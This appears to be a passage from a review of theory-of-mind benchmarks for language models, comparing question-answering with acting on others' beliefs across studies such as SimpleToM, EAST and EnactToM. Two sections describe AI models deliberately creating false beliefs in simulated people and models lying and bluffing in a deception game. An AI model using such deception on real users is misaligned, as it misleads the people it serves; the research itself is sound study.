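XToM attributes some of the differences to culture. For example, models did worse on a FANToM conversation about festivals after translation, perhaps because the references were less familiar in the other languages. But translated questions can't test whether a model knows that people in different places would understand the same behaviour differently. XToM requires every version of a question to have the same meaning and gold answer, which excludes questions whose correct answer depends on culture.

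This matters much more for tactful speech than for questions about where someone thinks an object is. Liu and colleagues point out that people communicate more indirectly in some cultures, which could change how they reason about white lies. Where everyone understands "I have to work" as a polite refusal, Pearl would not be deceived, and Jamey's remark would hardly count as a lie. A faithful translation of TactfulToM would still mark Pearl as believing the remark.

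ToMBench was first written in Chinese, but its Chinese and English versions share one set of gold answers, so it can't test for differences in norms. To do that, researchers would have to write the items separately in each place and let local people decide the answers.

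## Acting on what others believe: from answering questions to interaction

Researchers at Google and several universities reported in 2023 that a model can correctly predict where somebody will look for a lost object and then fail to infer that this person needs help finding it. Most of the benchmarks described so far couldn't have revealed this, because the model only answers questions about people described in a text, such as FANToM's transcripts.

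### Whom to tell about the suit

*How FaR Are Large Language Models From Agents with Theory-of-Mind?* converts about 500 ToMi stories into a task called Thinking for Doing. In one story, Owen leaves the room while a suit is in the cupboard, and Nathan then moves it to a basket. The original question is where Owen will look for the suit. The converted story adds that both men plan to use the suit soon, and the model has to choose who would benefit most from being told where it is. The answer is Owen, since Nathan moved it himself.

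| | Where will he look? | Whom would you help? |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Bison | 87% | 16% |
| PaLM 2 Unicorn | 87% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 | 74% | 15% |
| GPT-4 | 93% | 50% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 26% |
| People | 100% | 90% |

The human figure of 90% seems to be the share of stories on which at least 19 of 20 people agreed, not an average score. At least 17 of the 20 agreed on each of the remaining stories in the sample, so people must have given the majority's answer at least 94% of the time.

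The researchers then added hints to find out which step the models were missing. A reminder that the containers were in the same room as the characters made little difference. Scores rose a great deal when the hint was that the useful information concerned an object's location, or that Owen would look in the cupboard. The cupboard hint mentions only Owen, so a model might have chosen him for that reason alone. The location hint doesn't have this problem, and the higher scores with it suggest that the models could work out what Owen believed but didn't identify that belief as relevant.

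A method called Foresee and Reflect raised GPT-4's score from 50% to 71%. It instructs the model to predict what each character will do next and what difficulties they may face, then consider which action would help.

### Mary and the mouldy crisps

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) made a simpler comparison, with three questions about each very short story. In one story, a can of Pringles in a supermarket contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up and walks to the cashier.

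| What the question tests | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Is Mary aware of the mould? | No |
| Behaviour | Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? | Pay |
| Judgement | She paid. Was that reasonable? | Yes |

A reader who knows the first answer needs almost nothing else to work out the other two. Yet *SimpleToM* reports that the best models often got the first question right, did much worse on the second, and did worse still on the third. In Chung and colleagues' run, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 31% on the last two kinds of question, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must usually have answered as if people like Mary knew about the mould.

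Some errors on the judgement questions may come from the word "reasonable". Paying was reasonable given what Mary knew, but buying mouldy food is a bad idea given the facts, and the question doesn't specify which standard applies. The behaviour question is clearer, though it mentions reporting the mould, which might suggest that Mary has noticed it. A model that has just answered that she hasn't should be able to ignore this suggestion.

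### A partner who always plays rock

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are "broken" for language models because they measure only what the researchers call literal theory of mind, the ability to predict others' actions or the beliefs, feelings or intentions behind them. These benchmarks leave out functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to a particular partner.

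Tests for people need to measure only literal theory of mind, because we assume that someone who expects an opponent to play rock will play paper. Riemer and colleagues argue that we can't assume this of a language model, whose answer to a question may have little to do with how it behaves.

They define the literal error as a distance D between a partner's actions a and the model's predictions â:

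literal error = D(φ(a₁, ..., a_T), φ(â₁, ..., â_T)),

where T is the number of rounds and φ picks out the feature to be predicted, such as the actions themselves or the belief behind them. They measure functional theory of mind by regret, the reward a model misses by not playing the best response to its partner:

regret = Σₜ (rₜ* − rₜ),

where rₜ is the model's reward in round t and rₜ* is the reward from the best response.

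In the simplest experiment, a model plays 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner who makes the same move every time. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The best response earns 1 point per round and random play averages 0, so random play has an average regret of 1 per round. The table compares three models with a simple learning program that records past moves and their results.

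| | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |

The last column follows from the first. Suppose the partner plays rock. If the model expects paper and acts on that prediction, it plays scissors and loses, for a regret of 2. If the model expects scissors, it plays rock and ties, for a regret of 1. A wrong prediction therefore adds about 1.5 points of regret on average. Mixtral was wrong 3.3% of the time, so its average regret is about 0.033 × 1.5, or 0.05.

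Mixtral's actual regret was more than ten times as high. That corresponds to winning about 64% of the rounds, if Mixtral tied and lost equally often in the rest. Llama 2 70B did barely better than random play. Riemer and colleagues found that models tended to choose the three moves about equally often, which is the safest strategy against an unknown opponent but a poor one against somebody who has played rock 50 times in a row.

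A defender of the older benchmarks could reply that this is a failure of planning or exploration, not of theory of mind. An agent may understand its partner and still choose moves badly, or keep trying new ones when it should stick with what works. The learning program has no concept of a mind, and it does well because it has a good exploration rule. Riemer and colleagues accept that functional theory of mind doesn't require a model of anyone's mental states, since they define the ability by the problem it solves. In Hu and colleagues' terms, they are interested in matching behaviour, not the computation behind it.

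The reply is not very convincing for this game. Once a model predicts rock, it needs only the rule that paper beats rock, and after a few rounds there is nothing left to explore. The reply is more convincing for complicated tasks, in which a model might understand everyone involved and still lose track of its plan. To separate failures of understanding from failures of planning, researchers need a control in which the model is given all the relevant information and only has to plan.

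The models in the table are also old, so the results don't show how the models of late 2026 would play. Riemer and colleagues report that Llama 3 did better than Llama 2.

### Forecasting a conversation from a profile

Later researchers often use "functional" more loosely than Riemer and colleagues do. By Riemer and colleagues' 2025 definitions, asking whether Mary will pay still tests literal theory of mind, because the model predicts her behaviour and doesn't have to adapt its own. The same is true of the task that *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) presents as a test of functional theory of mind.

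DialToM uses real conversations from counselling, emotional support and persuasion. In the first task, a model reads part of a conversation and works out what one speaker believes, wants, intends, feels and knows, and how much they trust the other speaker. In the second, the model is given only a written profile of these six states and chooses which of four continuations fits it. Yadav and colleagues withhold the conversation because a model could otherwise choose whichever continuation stays on topic.

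Most of the 14 models scored at least 80% on the first task but near or below the 25% chance level on the second. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception, scoring about 83% on the second. Weaker models scored up to 76 points higher when given Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning, though that reasoning may simply reveal the answer.

People also found the second task difficult. The checkers agreed much less than on the first task, and only 54.3% of the questions passed the checks, compared with 83.25% for the first. A professional counsellor then answered all 20 sampled questions correctly, which Yadav and colleagues call evidence of a stark gap between people and AI. But the 95% confidence interval for a perfect score on 20 questions starts at about 84%, so the counsellor's true accuracy may be barely higher than Gemini 3 Pro's.

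The task is also rather artificial, since people seldom have to predict what someone will say from a list of mental states without having heard the conversation. The models' scores rose steadily as the researchers restored parts of the conversation. This may show, as Yadav and colleagues think, that the models rely on the topic, but people would presumably do better with more context too.

### Two players and four words

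*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) presents EAST, a game in which a model has to adapt to a partner. It is based on Schelling points, which are choices that people converge on without communicating because something makes them stand out. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words in random order. They can't talk to each other, and they win if they pick the same word.

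In one scenario, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The best choice depends on who knows whose profession:

| Who knows the other's profession | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Stitches | It fits both professions |
| Only the tailor | Scalpel | The surgeon can go only by her own profession, and the tailor knows this |
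| Neither | Bicycle | It doesn't depend on either profession |

Each player's prompt also includes what the other knows. For instance, when only the tailor knows the other player's profession, the surgeon is told that the tailor knows hers.

Rocca and colleagues, who work at Google, tested 14 models. Each model played 90 games, covering ten scenarios in all three states of knowledge with each of three prompts. The researchers asked for only the word in one prompt and for step-by-step reasoning in another, and in the third they told the model to think about what the other player knew.

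Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word nearly every time, whether both players or only one knew the other's profession. Most of the other models did so in fewer than half of the games when both knew, and in about 20–30% when only one did. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word in 1 game out of 16, or about 6%, so the weaker models did better than chance. When only one player knew the other's profession, that player usually made the mistake. The tailor would choose "fabric" or "stitches", although the surgeon couldn't know that her partner was a tailor.

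When neither player knew the other's profession, almost every model failed unless prompted to think about what the other player knew. Even with this prompt, most succeeded in only 10–30% of games. Gemini 3.1 Pro also struggled without it. Most failures happened because at least one player chose the word for its own profession.

The models' written reasoning contains some plain mistakes about who knows what. In a one-sided game, one tailor began, "The surgeon knows I'm a tailor", which contradicts the prompt. But Rocca and colleagues also found many games in which both players described each other's knowledge correctly and still chose different words. Thinking for Doing found the same kind of gap between knowing what others believe and acting on it.

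The researchers chose the expected words themselves, and some of their choices are debatable. A tailor who sees "scalpel" on the list might guess that her partner is a surgeon, even if nobody has told her. If the surgeon likewise guesses that she is a tailor, both could reasonably settle on "stitches". They would win the game as the prompt describes it, but their match would not count as the expected one.

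A pair could also win every game by always choosing the word that comes first in the alphabet, without considering anyone's profession or knowledge. When neither player knows the other's profession, this rule produces the expected word in six of the ten scenarios, including "bicycle" for the tailor and the surgeon. The rule is a sensible way to coordinate, but it has little to do with the reasoning that EAST is meant to measure.

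Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the scenarios, judged the players' reasoning and got the best score. The judging can't have affected the score, because only the words determine whether a game is won or lost. Writing the scenarios might have affected it, since the game depends on which words seem related to which jobs. A model that doesn't produce "server" as the link between a chef and a software engineer, or "school" as the link between a marine biologist and a maths teacher, will miss the expected word even if it reasons correctly about its partner's situation.

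The evidence is also limited in some ways. Each model played only ten games for each combination of prompt and state of knowledge, and two of the ten scenarios pair a tailor with a surgeon. Rocca and colleagues conclude that only frontier models succeed, but Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only frontier model they tested, and most of the others are small. There is no human baseline, so we don't know how often two people would settle on "bicycle".

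*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey published in October, similarly concludes that models cooperate readily but coordinate poorly across social games. It also concludes that larger models and standard reasoning methods don't reliably do better, which is hard to reconcile with Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead in EAST.

### Sharing a house with limited messages

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts models in a simulated house, where usually two or three of them have to complete a task together. Each model has private information, can enter only certain rooms and can send only a few messages. In one task, a model knows which cabinet an object belongs on but tells its partners only after they have used up their messages and put the object on the wrong one.

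The benchmark has 300 tasks. A program computes the functional score by checking whether the objects end up in the right places. At the end, each model also answers questions about what the others know, such as what state another model thinks the fridge is in, and these answers give the literal score.

EnactToM partly controls for planning failures. Before accepting a task, Juneja and colleagues run it with everyone's private information revealed to all the models, and reject it if the models still fail. Without this step, 51% of the generated tasks were physically impossible even with full information. Models could still fail an accepted task through poor planning, though, because when information is private they also have to decide what to put in the few messages they can send and when to send them. Doing this well takes planning as well as an understanding of what others know.

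On the harder half of the benchmark, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts, but they correctly answered 45% of the questions about each other's knowledge. Juneja and colleagues present this as a sharp gap between reporting what others know and acting on it. However, the first result counts a task only if all three attempts succeed, while the second is an average over single attempts. The table uses single attempts for both.

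| | Tasks completed, standard half | Questions answered, standard half | Tasks completed, hard half | Questions answered, hard half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Average of all seven | 18.7% | 19.1% | 5.2% | 45.0% |

The gap between answering questions and completing tasks is still very large on the hard half. It disappears on the standard half, where both Gemini models completed tasks more often than they answered questions correctly. A model wrote the tasks for both halves from examples that other models had mostly failed, with a slightly higher share of failures for the hard half. This selects for tasks that are hard to complete but not for questions that are hard to answer, so it may have created much of the gap.

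The published error margins are consistent with testing 40 tasks from each half, not the full 150. With 40 tasks, a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%.

Juneja and colleagues also examined 40 failures by hand and attributed 37 to problems with who knew what. In eight of these, a model did its part of the job but never made sure the teammate who needed to know had found out. In four, models used their messages on the wrong recipient or on something unimportant. One model first wrote to a partner who couldn't receive the message, then sent an irrelevant fact to one who could.

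### Arranging what somebody will believe

The Sally-Anne story can also be reversed so that the model has to cause Sally's false belief. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues built 600 such tasks in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), using ExploreToM's rules for who learns what. The model can move objects and send people in and out of rooms, but can't tell them anything.

Suppose the goal is for Liam to believe that a clock is in the cupboard when it is in a drawer. The model could put the clock in the cupboard, bring Liam into the room to see it, send him out and then move the clock to the drawer. Harder tasks combine up to three goals, or involve one person's beliefs about another's beliefs.

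GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the tasks. It was the only one of six models to do better than the 40 human participants, although its success varied more than theirs across settings, such as a hospital or a wedding. The participants used a click-and-drag display instead of written commands. They had to pass two simple tasks to join the study, so the human score excludes anyone who couldn't use the interface or didn't understand the task.

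Both people and models had more trouble creating false beliefs than true ones. Giving Liam a true belief only requires letting him see the clock, but giving him a false one also requires keeping him from seeing it move. Slater and colleagues call the difference a positive sign for safety, because false beliefs are more likely to do harm. But the difference seems to come from the extra steps rather than any reluctance to deceive, so it may shrink as models get better at planning.

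The study also tests directly whether acting is harder than answering. For every task, Slater and colleagues wrote a story in which the goal had already come about, and a model passed if it correctly answered a question about each part of the goal. On the false-belief tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success when acting were about an eighth of its odds when answering. At that ratio, a model that passed 80% of the question sets would complete about a third of the tasks.

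GPT-5's performance did not differ significantly between stating others' beliefs and using them. The significance threshold was strict (p < 0.001), so a modest gap could still exist, but the result suggests that the gap isn't a permanent feature of language models, at least where the rules are this clear. The people in these tasks do nothing unless the model moves them, and they never consider why they are being moved.

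*The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes many matches between AI models of Blood on the Clocktower, a game of deception. A few players secretly belong to an evil team and know who their teammates are, while the good players have to work out whom to trust. The players vote to execute someone every day, and the leader of the evil team kills someone every night. An evil player therefore has to keep track of what the others have heard and tell a story that fits it.

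Patel reports that models invented elaborate schemes together and improvised bluffs, and that opposing models sometimes exposed these schemes by pooling what they knew. The models were weak at long-term strategy. They played only against each other, so their success doesn't show that they could deceive people or detect when people are deceiving them.

### Whether higher scores help anyone

All these tests still use invented partners. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, studied whether methods that raise scores on theory-of-mind benchmarks also make a model more useful to the person talking to it. They applied four methods to Llama 3.1 8B and three of them to GPT-4o:

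- Foresee and Reflect, the prompt from Thinking for Doing.
- A prompt that tells the model to take the other person's perspective.
- Training on correct answers to theory-of-mind questions, as in the ExploreToM paper.
- Reinforcement learning on such questions, which they could not apply to GPT-4o.

They adapted each method to conversation, for example by replacing the main character's name in the training stories with "I". All four methods had improved the models' scores on existing benchmarks.

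Gong and colleagues first tested the models in simulated conversations. Some conversations had a definite goal, such as solving a maths problem, writing code or editing a document. In others, the model supported someone in distress, and its replies were rated for qualities such as empathy, clarity and safety. Then 100 people each chose a personal problem, such as a crisis at work, and discussed it over three rounds. In each round, they ranked replies from different versions of the same model without knowing which version wrote each reply, and the conversation continued from the reply they liked best.

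These are the results for GPT-4o. The first column covers maths, physics and moral reasoning, and the second gives the overall rating on one of the two sets of counselling conversations.

| Version of GPT-4o | Questions answered correctly | Counselling rating | Average rank from people (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 83.2% | 7.37 | 2.53 |
| Foresee and Reflect | 83.4% | 7.58 | 2.48 |
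| Perspective prompt | 82.6% | 7.58 | 2.43 |
| Trained on correct answers | 83.3% | 7.40 | 2.56 |

None of the four methods reliably helped with the goal-directed tasks. All of them slightly lowered Llama's overall score on the academic questions, and training on correct answers reduced its physics score by 6.6 points.

The two prompts improved GPT-4o's counselling ratings by a small but statistically significant amount. In one example, a user mentions taking photos at an art gallery. The unchanged model offers to answer any questions, while the prompted versions guess what the user might want to know. Reinforcement learning improved Llama's listening ratings but lowered its ethics ratings by 0.35 and 0.40 points on the two sets of counselling conversations.

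The people who ranked the replies hardly noticed any of this. With four replies to rank, the average rank is 2.5, and every version of GPT-4o averaged within 0.07 of that. The differences were not significant for GPT-4o (p = 0.52) or Llama (p = 0.94). The published statistics are consistent with about 50 people for each model, which is too few to rule out a slight preference. People ranked Foresee and Reflect first 29.1% of the time and the unchanged GPT-4o first 21.9% of the time, so the prompt may have helped a little.

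The study gives reason not to treat a higher benchmark score as an improvement for users, particularly when the score comes from training on similar questions. The gains from training on ExploreToM's questions didn't carry over even to FANToM, so that training probably wouldn't make a model much better at comforting someone.

The results are less informative about the scores of models that differ in other ways. Gong and colleagues compared versions of the same two models, both from 2024, rather than models that had reached different scores without special prompts or training. A stronger model may do better both on ToMATO and in conversation. Theory of mind also could not help much with some of the tasks, because a user who wants the answer to a physics problem, for example, mostly needs a model that is good at physics.
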